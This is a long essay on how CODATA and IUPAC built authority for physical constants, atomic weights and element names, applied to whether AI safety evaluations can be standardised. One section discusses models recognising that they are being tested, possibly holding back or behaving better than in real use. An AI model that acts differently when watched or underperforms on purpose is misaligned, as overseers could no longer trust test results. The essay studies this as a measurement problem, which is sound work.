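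In 2022, the group considered a theoretical value for the muon's magnetism but left it out and recommended the experimental value. Two experiments agreed with each other, though they used the same magnet, which physicists had moved from Brookhaven to Fermilab. The theoretical value differed from theirs by 4.2 times the combined uncertainty. Part of the theoretical calculation was in question, and unknown particles might also have affected the muon in a way the theory didn't include, so averaging theory and experiment could have hidden a discovery. For the electron, however, the group does combine theory with experiment, which gives one of the three main values of the fine-structure constant. The group therefore has to judge how far to trust each theory as well as each experiment.

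Its members don't always agree. At the 2022 meeting, five voted to send another committee an opinion about the treatment of angles in the system of units, two voted against and four abstained. The group sent the opinion but noted that there was no consensus.

### Closing dates and published reasons

The first three sets of values came from the adjustments of 1973, 1986 and 1998. The group has made a new adjustment every four years since then. Each has a closing date, which for the 2022 adjustment was midnight on 31 December 2022. Results had to be available by then, at least as preprints.

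A fixed deadline makes it harder for the group to wait for a result it would like or to stop before one it wouldn't. But the recommended values can be out of date when they appear. A measurement of the mass of the helium nucleus came out after the 2022 deadline and differed from the recommended value by three times the combined uncertainty, but the group could not consider it until the next adjustment.

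The group publishes a long review article with each adjustment. The latest article lists the input data with their original uncertainties, the observational equations and the expansion factors, and explains the main omissions. Publishing these details matters partly because members often judge colleagues' work, and sometimes their own. David Newell, for example, belongs to the group and co-authored the new NIST measurement of gravity. An outsider can use the article to repeat the calculation with different choices, although the conflict of interest remains.

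AI testers could easily copy these habits by announcing a closing date, listing every result they considered and explaining each omission. The four-year cycle would suit them less well because the AI models people use, unlike the mass of the electron, will have changed by 2030.

The next closing date is 31 December 2026. BIPM's *CODATA-TGFC* (2026) lists a meeting of the group on 5 and 6 November, and CODATA's *Mission and objectives* gives early 2027 as the date for results. That may be optimistic, since those of the 2022 adjustment didn't come out until 2024.

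The new measurement of gravity is in time for this adjustment, but it may not change the recommended value much. BIPM's 2014 result, from the same balance, had a stated uncertainty of 24 parts per million. If the new result is about as precise and the group added it to the other 16, the recommended value would fall from 6.67430 to about 6.67428, well within its present uncertainty. The group could also decide that the new result casts doubt on BIPM's earlier ones, and dropping those would lower the value further.

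### How the 2017 values became units

The group made an extra adjustment in 2017 because the world's governments were about to redefine four units, including the kilogram. The kilogram was then the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris, and physicists measured the Planck constant in terms of it. The new system would give the Planck constant an exact value and use it to define the kilogram. Someone had to choose that value so that the new kilogram would match the old one as closely as measurements allowed.

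The special adjustment supplied values for the Planck constant, the charge of the electron, the Boltzmann constant (for temperature) and the Avogadro constant (for amounts of substance). Its rules were stricter than usual, requiring that a journal had published or accepted each result by 1 July 2017. A single experiment could still have a large influence. CNRS News expected one French measurement to contribute 55% of the value of the Boltzmann constant. The member states of the Metre Convention adopted the values unanimously on 16 November 2018, and the new definitions took effect on 20 May 2019.

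Fixing these constants moved the uncertainty to other quantities. The mass of a mole of carbon-12 used to be exactly 12 grams by definition, but physicists now have to measure it. The 2022 value is about one part in a billion above 12 grams. That difference is more than three times the value's uncertainty, but far too small to affect ordinary chemistry.

In a note whose later versions cover the special adjustment, Pavese (2015) worried that CODATA's method might mix physical reasons with other needs. The concern seems fair for 2017, when the timetable for redefining the units determined the closing date for data. CODATA couldn't have redefined the units by itself, because its recommended values bind nobody. The four values from 2017 became the basis of the world's units because governments voted for them.

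### Do larger uncertainties hide error?

Expansion factors can seem to hide an embarrassing disagreement. In 2022 they raised the probability from 0.001% to 83%, although the experiments hadn't changed. The 83% isn't evidence that the laboratories now agree, because the group chose the factors to reduce the disagreement. The group also applies the same factor to careful and careless work, so if one measurement of gravity is badly wrong, it still multiplies the uncertainties of the other 15 by 3.9.

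Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, calls the underlying problem a "dilemma of safety versus precision". A wider range is more likely to contain the true value but is less useful.

The best defence of the factors is that the alternative, dropping the outliers, requires knowing which measurements are wrong. Physicists have tried to find out. One team investigated whether stray magnetic fields had distorted BIPM's measurements of gravity and concluded that this was unlikely. NIST spent ten years replicating the experiment and didn't find the cause either. Dropping the outliers without an explanation would give a smaller uncertainty, but nobody would have good reason to believe it.

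The factors also make the disagreement visible. Anyone who reads the review article can see that CODATA multiplied the uncertainties of the gravity measurements by 3.9, look up the original uncertainties and undo the multiplication. CODATA says one benefit of identifying inconsistencies is that it stimulates new experiments. But people who see only the final table, or the wallet card that the group has distributed, can't tell whether the wider uncertainty comes from imprecise experiments or from precise ones that contradict each other.

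The record since 2018 suggests that stated uncertainties can still be too small. Mohr and colleagues compared the 2018 and 2022 values of 44 constants and found that 23 had changed by more than their 2018 uncertainty. Sixteen of those 23 were the fine-structure constant, which changed by 4.5 times its uncertainty, and 15 constants whose values depend on it. Most of the change in the fine-structure constant came from the Paris laboratory, which had improved its rubidium experiment and found unrecognised errors in the earlier version. Of the other 28 constants, seven changed by more than their uncertainty, which is about what one would expect if the stated uncertainties were accurate.

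An expansion factor can account only for disagreement that someone has already found. Mohr and colleagues want more laboratories to repeat each other's measurements by different methods, although they admit this is less glamorous than being first.

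## How did IUPAC's numbers and names win acceptance without legal force, and when did they fail to?

Customs officials, drug makers and gas companies use IUPAC's atomic weights, although governments have never voted on them as they did on CODATA's 2017 values. IUPAC's names for the elements are also voluntary, and in the 1990s American chemists refused to use several of them.

### A committee elected by post

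An element's atomic weight is the average mass of its atoms on an agreed scale. Chemists need it to convert numbers of atoms into ordinary weights. *Atomic Weights and the International Committee* (Holden, 2004) reports that by the 1890s chemists had published so many different values that it was causing trouble in trade. Two chemists using different values could analyse the same shipment and calculate different amounts of metal in it.

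The American Chemical Society made Frank Clarke its one-member committee on atomic weights, and he published his first table in 1894. The German chemical society appointed a three-member committee in 1897, which in March 1899 invited other countries' societies to send delegates to an international committee.

That committee had 57 members and did all its business by letter. This was slow, so the Germans asked the members to elect a committee of three. Only 16 voted. Clarke got 11 votes, Edward Thorpe of England nine and Karl Seubert of Germany eight. The French chemist Henri Moissan, who had received one vote, joined in 1903. De Laeter, in *History of the CIAAW in the Service of Chemistry*, attributes this to a strong feeling that France had to have a member.

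The committee also had to choose a scale. Atomic weights are ratios, so chemists have to fix the value of one element and measure the others against it. Teachers liked hydrogen = 1 because beginners could understand it. Laboratory chemists preferred oxygen = 16 because they measured most elements against oxygen, and because on the hydrogen scale every new measurement of the hydrogen-oxygen ratio would change the whole table.

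In October 1899 the delegates favoured oxygen over hydrogen as the standard for atomic weights by 40 to seven, with two accepting either. German chemistry teachers protested, as did the committee revising the US Pharmacopeia, the American book of standards for medicines. In a later poll, chemists favoured hydrogen by 106 to 78. The small committee then published its tables on both scales until a new survey of the large committee found 31 members for oxygen, two for hydrogen and nine for both, with 17 abstaining. From 1906 it used only oxygen. Waiting had meant a few years of clumsy tables, but by the end hardly anyone still insisted on hydrogen.

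The First World War did more damage. The committee published in every year except 1918, and De Laeter, a former chair of the commission, wrote that it "preserved continuity" through the war. But Holden found that its correspondence with Wilhelm Ostwald, who had replaced Seubert, ended in 1916 and never resumed. When chemists from the Allied countries founded IUPAC in 1919, they took over the committee and kept Germany out. In 1920 IUPAC also turned down a Swiss member because neutral Switzerland hadn't joined IUPAC's parent council.

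The Germans set up their own committee under Ostwald, which reported every year. The international committee published a full revision in 1925 but not another until 1931. Kragh (2017) recounts in *The Search for Superheavy Elements* that the two committees also disagreed about element 72. The Germans quickly accepted the name hafnium. The international committee, several of whose members sympathised with a rival French claim, left the element out of its 1925 periodic table and then accepted two names for it, hafnium and celtium.

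Germany joined in 1930, on condition that the union change its name. The union then asked the national committees to stop publishing atomic weight tables, and in 1931 its new atomic weights committee chose the name hafnium.

### From oxygen to carbon-12

In 1929 two chemists discovered that natural oxygen contains small amounts of two heavier isotopes (atoms of the same element with different masses). Chemists kept 16 as the atomic weight of the natural mixture, while physicists assigned 16 to the most common isotope, oxygen-16. The two scales differed by about 275 parts per million, though the exact difference depended on the sample because oxygen in water has a slightly different isotope mixture from oxygen in air.

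The committee discussed the problem in its 1932 report and decided that having two scales was acceptable to everyone. Edward Wichers, who became its president in 1949, was less satisfied with this. He first tried to set the difference between the two scales by definition, and when that failed, he asked for proposals for a single scale that both professions could accept.

The physicist Alfred Nier proposed the successful scale in April 1957, in a hotel bar in Amsterdam, when he suggested to his colleague Josef Mattauch that they set the mass of the isotope carbon-12 at exactly 12. Physicists already used carbon as a secondary standard in their instruments. Chemists would have to change their values by only 42 parts per million, compared with 275 if they adopted the physicists' oxygen scale. For an element with an atomic weight of 100, that is a change of 0.004 instead of 0.028. Physicists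 would have to change their values by more, a little over 300 parts per million.

Mattauch persuaded the physicists to accept the new scale, and Wichers persuaded the chemists. IUPAP, the physicists' union, approved it in 1960, and IUPAC followed in 1961. Neither union could have imposed a scale on the other, and they took more than 30 years to remove a discrepancy that both understood well.

### Why some atomic weights are now ranges

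A common scale doesn't guarantee a single value for each element. If a fraction $x_1$ of the atoms in a sample have relative mass $m_1$, a fraction $x_2$ have relative mass $m_2$, and so on, the atomic weight of the element in that sample is

$$A_r = x_1 m_1 + x_2 m_2 + \dots$$

An element with isotopes of mass 10 and 11 would have an atomic weight of 10.80 in a rock where 20% of its atoms are the lighter isotope, and 10.81 in a rock where 19% are. Both values are correct, and their average would match neither rock.

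Coplen and Holden's *Atomic Weights* (2011) explained to chemists why the atomic weights in their textbooks were no longer constants of nature. For some elements, the commission now publishes an interval instead of a single value. It used to give argon's atomic weight as 39.948 ± 0.001. Prohaska, Irrgeher and Gröning's *Standard atomic weights of the elements 2021 (IUPAC Technical Report)* gives a range from 39.792 to 39.963, which is about 85 times as wide.

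Unlike CODATA's uncertainty for the gravitational constant, this range needn't shrink as experiments improve. Better measurements of argon would show more exactly how much its atomic weight varies, and might widen the range.

Some atomic weights also become less certain when a new measurement exposes an error in an old one. Meija, then the commission's chair, wrote in *Isotopic Abundances and Atomic Weights* (2019) that nearly one in ten revisions makes a value less precise. For ytterbium, two modern measurements differed by more than ten standard uncertainties.

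An interval is awkward for anyone who needs a single number for a calculation, so the commission also publishes single "abridged" values (IUPAC, 2022). The old single value for argon could be wrong by as much as 0.4% for an unusual sample, but for most commercial purposes it matters more that the buyer and seller use the same number.

De Laeter recalls a serious move within IUPAC in 1969 to abolish the commission, on the grounds that atomic weights were already more accurate than chemists needed. By the 1980s chemists had found a use for the extra accuracy, because small differences between samples can show where a material came from. A Mexican standard for fruit juice now relies on isotope measurements to detect added industrial sweeteners.

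### How the numbers got into law

The commission, now called the Commission on Isotopic Abundances and Atomic Weights (CIAAW), can't make anyone use its table. Experts publish the numbers, and people with authority make them compulsory by citing them in a law, regulation or contract. Meija collected examples in 2017 for *International Recognition*, a page on the commission's website.

US customs rules on "drawback", a refund of duty, required companies to use atomic weights to calculate how much of an element a pure compound contained. A kilogram of pure zinc oxide, for example, contains about 803 grams of zinc. The passage Meija quotes doesn't name the commission, presumably because nobody expected a dispute over whose atomic weights to use. A 1959 US rule on narcotics did name it, but used a title it had lost in 1930.

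The US Pharmacopeia specifies the commission's values for calculating molecular weights and for its tests of medicines. Many countries recognise the Pharmacopeia in their laws, so a drug company may be legally required to use the commission's numbers. The Pharmacopeia's revisers opposed the oxygen scale around 1900, but the Pharmacopeia now relies on the body that chose that scale.

ISO 6976, the standard for calculating the heating value of natural gas, also requires the commission's atomic weights. Chemists know how much heat a given number of methane molecules produces, but a buyer may want the heat per kilogram. The conversion uses the mass of one mole of methane, about 16.04 grams, which is calculated from the atomic weights of carbon and hydrogen. A gas company has to follow the standard only if a regulator or a contract requires it.

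Even the treaty-based metrology system has used the commission's figures. The unit of temperature once depended on the temperature at which ice, liquid water and vapour coexist, which varies slightly with the isotopes in the water. In 2005 CIPM specified which mixture of isotopes to use and took the figures from the commission.

A rule that adopts whatever values the commission establishes lets volunteers change a legal requirement without asking a legislature. Governments can tolerate this because so little depends on the changes. Chemistry World's *The atomic weights of most chemical elements aren’t constant* describes a revision of gadolinium's atomic weight from 157.250 to 157.249, a change of about six parts per million that is unlikely to attract lobbying. A law that made the release of an AI model depend on an outside body's test would give that body much more power.

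### Two laboratories and the same elements

No experiment can show what an element should be called. Since 1947 IUPAC has held that discoverers may propose a name but the union decides. This caused little trouble while one laboratory, at Berkeley in California, made nearly all the new elements. From the late 1950s, Soviet physicists, who soon had their own laboratory at Dubna, near Moscow, disputed Berkeley's claims and made claims of their own. Each side used its own names. Berkeley called element 104 rutherfordium, while Dubna called it kurchatovium, after the physicist who led the Soviet atomic bomb project.

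IUPAC's early attempts to deal with this failed. Its nomenclature commission suggested waiting five years before naming a new element, but both laboratories generally ignored this. In 1974 IUPAC and IUPAP appointed nine experts, three of them American and three Soviet, who never met as a group. The nomenclature commission then invented neutral temporary names based on atomic numbers, such as unnilhexium for element 106. Kragh searched Google Scholar for research papers from 1980 to 1995 that used that name and found none.

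According to *IUPAC and the Naming of Elements* (Robinson, 2019), the nomenclature commission had never wanted to judge who had discovered which element. In 1986 the two unions gave that job to a separate Transfermium Working Group, named after the elements beyond fermium (element 100). None of its nine members came from the United States, the Soviet Union or West Germany, where the competing laboratories were.

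The group published its criteria in 1991, before its verdicts. To get credit for a discovery, a laboratory had to show "beyond reasonable doubt" that a nucleus with a new atomic number had existed for at least $10^{-14}$ seconds, roughly the time a nucleus takes to collect its electrons and become an atom. The group's report, published in IUPAC's journal in 1993, divided the credit for elements 104 and 105 between Berkeley and Dubna. It gave 106 to the Americans and most of the credit for 107 to 109 to a German laboratory in Darmstadt.

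IUPAC invited all three laboratories to respond and printed their replies unedited. The Germans and Russians were fairly satisfied. Albert Ghiorso and Glenn Seaborg of Berkeley called the report "riddled with errors of omission and commission" and complained that a group with seven physics nominees and two chemistry nominees had undervalued their chemical evidence. They also complained that the group had met Dubna's scientists but not Berkeley's. That seems wrong, since Robinson's article records that the group visited Berkeley in June 1989 and met Seaborg. The group didn't change its conclusions.

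### The names of 1994

In August 1994, 20 chemists from 12 countries voted at the nomenclature commission's meeting in Hungary. They decided by 16 votes to four that no element should be named after a living person (IUPAC, 1994). This ruled out seaborgium, the Berkeley team's choice for element 106, because Seaborg was still alive.

The commission took all its names from the laboratories' proposals but moved some to different elements. Rutherfordium went from 104 to 106, and hahnium, which Berkeley had been using for 105, went to 108. Even chemists with no stake in the quarrel could object that anyone who came across "hahnium" in a paper would have to work out which list the author was following.

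| Element | American Chemical Society, 1994 | IUPAC, 1994 | IUPAC, 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | rutherfordium | dubnium | rutherfordium |
| 105 | hahnium | joliotium | dubnium |
| 106 | seaborgium | rutherfordium | seaborgium |
| 107 | nielsbohrium | bohrium | bohrium |
| 108 | hassium | hahnium | hassium |
| 109 | meitnerium | meitnerium | meitnerium |

Seaborg protested that nobody had ever denied undisputed discoverers the privilege of naming their element. Anthony Arduengo, an American member of the commission, replied in remarks reported by Berkeley Lab that discoverers only "have a right to suggest a name", which was correct under the rules.

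The American Chemical Society didn't treat the rules as final. *Heavy-element nomenclature*, in Chemical & Engineering News, reported that the society's nomenclature committee rejected IUPAC's names for elements 104 to 108 in autumn 1994. In 1995 the society's publications adopted its own list, according to CAS, which indexes chemical literature for the society. Deseret News described the society as the world's biggest scientific organisation, and other publishers looked to it for guidance on names. Without its agreement, IUPAC's names were unlikely to come into general use.

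### How IUPAC got the Americans back

IUPAC's leadership accepted the 1994 names as definitive within three weeks of the Hungarian meeting. A year later, in Guildford, England, it downgraded them to provisional and sent them out for comment. IUPAC (1997) attributed this to criticism of both the names and "the way that they had been processed".

Kragh writes that the Guildford meeting, under persistent American pressure, later replaced the 1994 names with a compromise list. IUPAC's own account includes only the provisional names of 1994, not the compromise list. If there was a formal compromise in 1995, it didn't last.

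Few of the comments came from ordinary chemists and most came from nuclear scientists, but they showed that chemists in general didn't much care whether an element's namesake was alive. When the commission met again in Maryland in August 1996, it dropped the rule and accepted seaborgium. It also moved rutherfordium back to element 104 and named element 105 after Dubna. The Darmstadt team got hassium but not nielsbohrium, because the commission consulted the Danish chemists' organisation, which preferred bohrium.

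IUPAC's Council approved the new list of names on 30 August 1997 by 64 votes to five, with 12 abstentions. In its press release, IUPAC (1997) acknowledged that its recommendations "carry no legal force but are normally viewed as authoritative throughout the world". The American Chemical Society's committee voted to accept the names soon afterwards, though its chair, John Secrist, said the list "was not perfect".

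### Was the concession political?

The reversal certainly looks political. Nobody had produced new evidence about who made element 106 first, and the commission abandoned a rule it had passed by four to one only two years earlier. A newspaper report on the website of Los Alamos National Laboratory refers to "bargaining", with a chemist from DuPont leading the American delegation. The final list matched the American society's list on three of the five disputed names and IUPAC's 1994 list on one. A small country's chemical society probably could not have achieved this, since few journals would have followed its list.

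But a name is only useful if people use it, so a large group's refusal to use one is a good reason to reconsider it. It wouldn't be a good reason to reconsider an atomic weight, whose accuracy doesn't depend on whether people accept it. IUPAC also owed its members the consultation, because its bylaws call for a five-month comment period and it had gone ahead with the 1994 names without one. And the Americans gave up two of their own names, hahnium and nielsbohrium.

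The best evidence that the concession was legitimate is that IUPAC conceded only the names. Berkeley had also wanted sole credit for elements 104 and 105, but the commission reaffirmed the working group's conclusions, and Berkeley still shares credit for both. IUPAC had given the two questions to different groups, which made it much easier to bargain over names without bargaining over the evidence.

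The consultation is harder to defend. Most respondents were nuclear scientists, some from the competing laboratories, so it was a better measure of how strongly interested parties felt than of what chemists thought.

IUPAC (2002) turned the lessons into a fixed procedure. A joint group with the physicists first establishes the discovery. The discoverers then propose a name, the public reviews it, and the Council votes. Miśkowiec found that the elements from 110 onwards were named with little controversy, although the end of the Cold War probably helped as much as the procedure did. American and Russian scientists discovered several of these elements together.

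The physicists were less happy when IUPAC announced the discovery of four elements in December 2015, apparently without consulting their own union, IUPAP. Cecilia Jarlskog, a former IUPAP president, accused IUPAC's managers of going behind the physicists' backs and proposed that IUPAP take the lead in future. IUPAC's Council ratified the four names in July 2017.

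## Do AI safety evaluations measure anything stable enough to standardise?

The result of an AI safety test is part measurement, like an atomic weight, and part convention, like an element's name. Anyone can record the model's answers, but people choose the questions, the scoring rule and the meaning of "dangerous". Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a CAISI post, that many evaluations don't state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement was valid.

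### From "dangerous" to a percentage

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model is dangerous in biology. Nobody can observe that directly, so the tester picks something narrower, such as whether the model could help a beginner grow a virus. The tester writes 200 questions about laboratory problems, collects the model's answers, has an expert or another model mark each one right or wrong, and reports a score of 61%. Someone in a company or government then treats the 61% as a measure of how dangerous the model is.

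A test of dangerous biological knowledge can go wrong at every step. If a beginner's main obstacle is poor manual skill rather than missing knowledge, the tester has chosen the wrong thing to ask about. The questions may cover only problems that are easy to write down. The marker may accept a fluent answer that would fail in a laboratory. And the percentage score counts a question about storing samples as much as one about making a virus spread more easily, so two models can get the same score when only one knows the dangerous part.

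Published tests often have these weaknesses. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Only 38% based their definitions on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. In 68%, the tester sends the model one message and scores the reply, although someone who wants help with a weapon can keep asking. Most (79%) rely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish more severe harm from less severe harm, and 14 of those include a principled reason for where they draw the lines.

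The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative. Their broad definition of safety includes bias and toxic language, so the figures may not apply to the private tests that CAISI and METR run for dangerous capabilities.

Even a well-made test gives a number that is hard to connect to harm. Yu and colleagues suggest combining the refusal rate with how often real users make each kind of request:

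$$\text{frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{share of real queries}$$

Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 84.8% of sexual ones, so in these tests it was about seven times as likely to answer a sexual prompt. Sexual requests were also more than 100 times as common in a collection of real conversations. Combining refusal rates and request frequency in the paper's formula gives about 11 answered self-harm requests per million queries and about 9,000 answered sexual ones. The paper reports a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula. These estimates assume that real users word their requests as testers do, and they leave out how much harm each answer causes.

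The same reviewers estimated that a model's failures on a copyright test might cost a medium-sized platform roughly $10,000 a year in legal damages. They multiplied five factors, only one of which, a failure rate of 0.6%, came from a safety test. The others were how many people use the platform, how many of them make requests like those in the test, how often rights holders sue and how much they win.

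### Questions that leak and tests that run out

Publishing an AI test can raise models' scores on it. Developers train models on text from the internet, and if that text includes the test questions, a model may have seen the answers beforehand. Researchers call this contamination. Yu and colleagues found that 89% of the benchmarks use fixed datasets, which have more time to leak the longer people use them.

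Contamination can bias a safety result in either direction. Training on the answers to a virology test makes a model look more dangerous than it is, while training to refuse a published list of harmful requests makes it look safer, since it may still answer the same requests when they are reworded. Testers could correct for the bias if they knew its size and direction, but Keller and colleagues list detecting contamination among the field's open questions.

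If an AI tester published every input, as CODATA does, models could be trained on the test questions, which would make their scores unreliable. Keeping the questions private avoids this, but outsiders then can't check whether the questions are any good.

Tests also become too easy. A test that the best models nearly always pass can't show which of them is more capable. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its newly enlarged set of tasks had relatively few that the latest models couldn't do. This soon made its time horizons, which express a model's ability as a length of human working time, imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the specific number literally.

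Harder tasks are expensive to create because someone has to find out how long they take people. METR's enlarged set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest.

### When the model can tell it is a test

Unlike the object measured in a key comparison, an AI model may pick up signs that it is being tested, such as an implausible company name or an oddly convenient chance to misbehave. If the model acts differently as a result, the evaluation measures its behaviour in tests rather than in ordinary use.

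Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could tell a random test from a random piece of real use about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer, more capable models are unlikely to be worse at this. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, but testers can't easily rule that out.

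A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested is a bigger problem for some tests than for others. A model that writes a working cyberattack without cheating has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test, but a model that fails may have been holding back. Tests of tendencies are affected most, because they are meant to show what the model does when it believes the situation is real. If a model could tell that an office job was simulated, its low rate of cheating there is weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real one.

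### Models that change or disappear

A name such as "GPT-4" covers several versions of a model, and a developer can also change the filters and tools around it. Yu and colleagues therefore want testers to record the exact access point, the date, the settings and, where possible, a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters.

The improvement METR measured between two versions of GPT-4 depended on which tasks it used. On its old set of tasks, the version from March 2023 had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes and the one from November 2023 had 8.5 minutes. On the revised set, the figures were 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. The confidence intervals were wide enough both times to allow for an improvement or for none.

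METR also switched to different testing software, Inspect. On the old tasks, the switch lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164 minutes. Much of these changes was probably noise, but GPT-4o and o3 did score significantly better with the old software, apparently because its prompts and tools suited them. On the new tasks, the choice of software barely changed the horizons.

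METR had estimates for 33 models on the old tasks but produced new ones for only 14, because some models were no longer available to test and others were too weak to affect the trend or would have needed major changes to the software. Nobody outside the developer can repeat a doubtful measurement of a withdrawn model, whereas NIST could repeat BIPM's measurement of gravity with the same balance.

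### A unit made of human working time

METR's time horizon is the nearest thing AI testing has to a unit of measurement. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures skill at software work, which could be useful to an attacker or to an ordinary business, so it is at most one part of what makes a model dangerous.

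METR first has software engineers attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For 29% of the 228 tasks, it had no valid measurements and used an expert's estimate instead. Each model then attempts each task several times, and an automatic scorer records success or failure.

The last step is to fit a curve to each model's results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give METR's formula as

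$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

where $p$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people $t$ minutes. The number $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and a larger $\alpha$ means a more capable model. When $p$ is one half, the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is

$$t_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$$

A hypothetical model with $\alpha = 6$ and $\beta = 1$ has a 50% horizon of $2^6$, or 64 minutes. Its chance of success is about 73% on a task half that long and 27% on one twice as long. Its 80% horizon is only about 25 minutes. A time horizon is therefore incomplete without its success rate.

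To a large extent, a model can do some hour-long tasks and can't do others, rather than having the same chance of success at each. If repeated attempts were independent, as METR's curve assumes, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one model at one task would be all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. The length of a task is therefore only a rough guide to whether a model can do it.

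### Are the minutes evenly spaced?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the shape of the relationship from the data. It was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs to improve much less to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

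Their two alternative statistical models predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's method did on all 12 measures tested. The correction matters most for AI models of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, but the data only cover tasks of up to 30 hours, so this agreement may not hold for longer ones.

The estimates of how long the tasks take people are uncertain too. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error in these times as large as the spread between individual people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. Their doubling time was more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

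METR's estimate of the doubling time is less stable when the tasks change. Its January revision added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the two estimates also used slightly different sets of models. METR thought the better task set was worth a slight change in "the quantity being estimated". Metrologists, by contrast, tried to avoid any such change when they redefined the kilogram.

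Outside software, the time a task takes people may not work at all as a scale of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success on video understanding, and that other researchers found the same for a broad range of paid work.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons with what AI companies see in their own research. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated to METR's scale were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because it uses extrapolated horizons and different tasks. It is still a good reason not to read a 20-hour horizon as the ability to do any 20-hour job, though it doesn't show that METR mismeasured performance on its own tasks.

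The capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks, has a similar weakness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Doubling every 3.6 months

METR's latest results come from new, harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best models in March 2025.

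METR also tested models on tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are easiest to train and test on tasks where a computer can check the answer, so a time horizon probably overstates how well they do on other tasks.

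At the current pace, time horizons would double about 13 times in the four years between CODATA's revisions, a 10,000-fold increase. This is not a forecast, but a table of AI results revised on CODATA's timetable would be useless for most of the time between revisions. Even the 18 months that BIPM allows for circulating an object between laboratories is long enough for five doublings, or a 32-fold increase.

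A unit can stay stable while the thing it measures changes quickly. Doctors measure growing children in centimetres, for example. But AI testers have to keep replacing the tasks they measure with, because the tasks become too easy for newer models. They need a way to connect each new set of tasks to the last one, much as linking laboratories connect regional measurement comparisons to worldwide ones.

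METR did something like this when it tested 14 models on both the old and the new tasks. The links are weaker when developers withdraw models. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, would work better because copies stay available and unchanged. Testers could agree to keep a few and run them on every new set of tasks. They would still have to keep the surrounding software fixed, and they would need to add newer models regularly because the older ones would eventually be too weak to provide much information about the hardest tasks.

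### Does AI need its own metrology?

Some researchers want to build a science of measurement for AI. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which came out of a 2025 conference of researchers from universities, companies and governments, included better metrology in its research agenda to make risk measurements precise and repeatable. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) goes further and calls for a formal theory. Perrier compares current AI evaluation to the Wild West and argues that engineers can't apply established methods of risk analysis until they know what kind of scale a test result is on.

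Perrier would start from the representational theory of measurement, in which measuring means assigning numbers whose relations match those between the things measured. Weight is easy to measure this way because a balance shows which of two stones is heavier, and two stones together weigh the sum of their weights. Models are much harder to rank by danger. If one is better at virology and another at hacking, ranking them requires deciding how much worse an epidemic is than a cyberattack, and people who agree on every test result can disagree about that.

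Within a single skill, models are easier to rank, but it is still hard to measure how far apart they are. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. A higher benchmark score is evidence that a model is better, but a small rise may reflect a huge gain in ability or hardly any. The flat stretch in METR's data is an example. If Lewis is right, testers can say that one model is more capable than another but not that progress is speeding up.

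Other critics object that safety depends on more than the model. Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to teenagers in a mental health crisis. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each fell below the standard for a good response in 12.5% of cases. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The burden figures are rough estimates of exposure, not counts of injured people, but testing the two models alone could not have revealed this difference.

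The objection is convincing against a single scale of danger, but less so against measuring the parts. A crash test doesn't predict how many people will die in a particular car, since that also depends on the roads and the drivers, but it still measures something useful about the car. Perrier accepts that AI systems have many attributes, change over time and behave differently in different settings, and proposes measuring hardware much as physicists would and behaviour more as psychologists do. Perrier adds that showing some property can't be measured would itself be useful.

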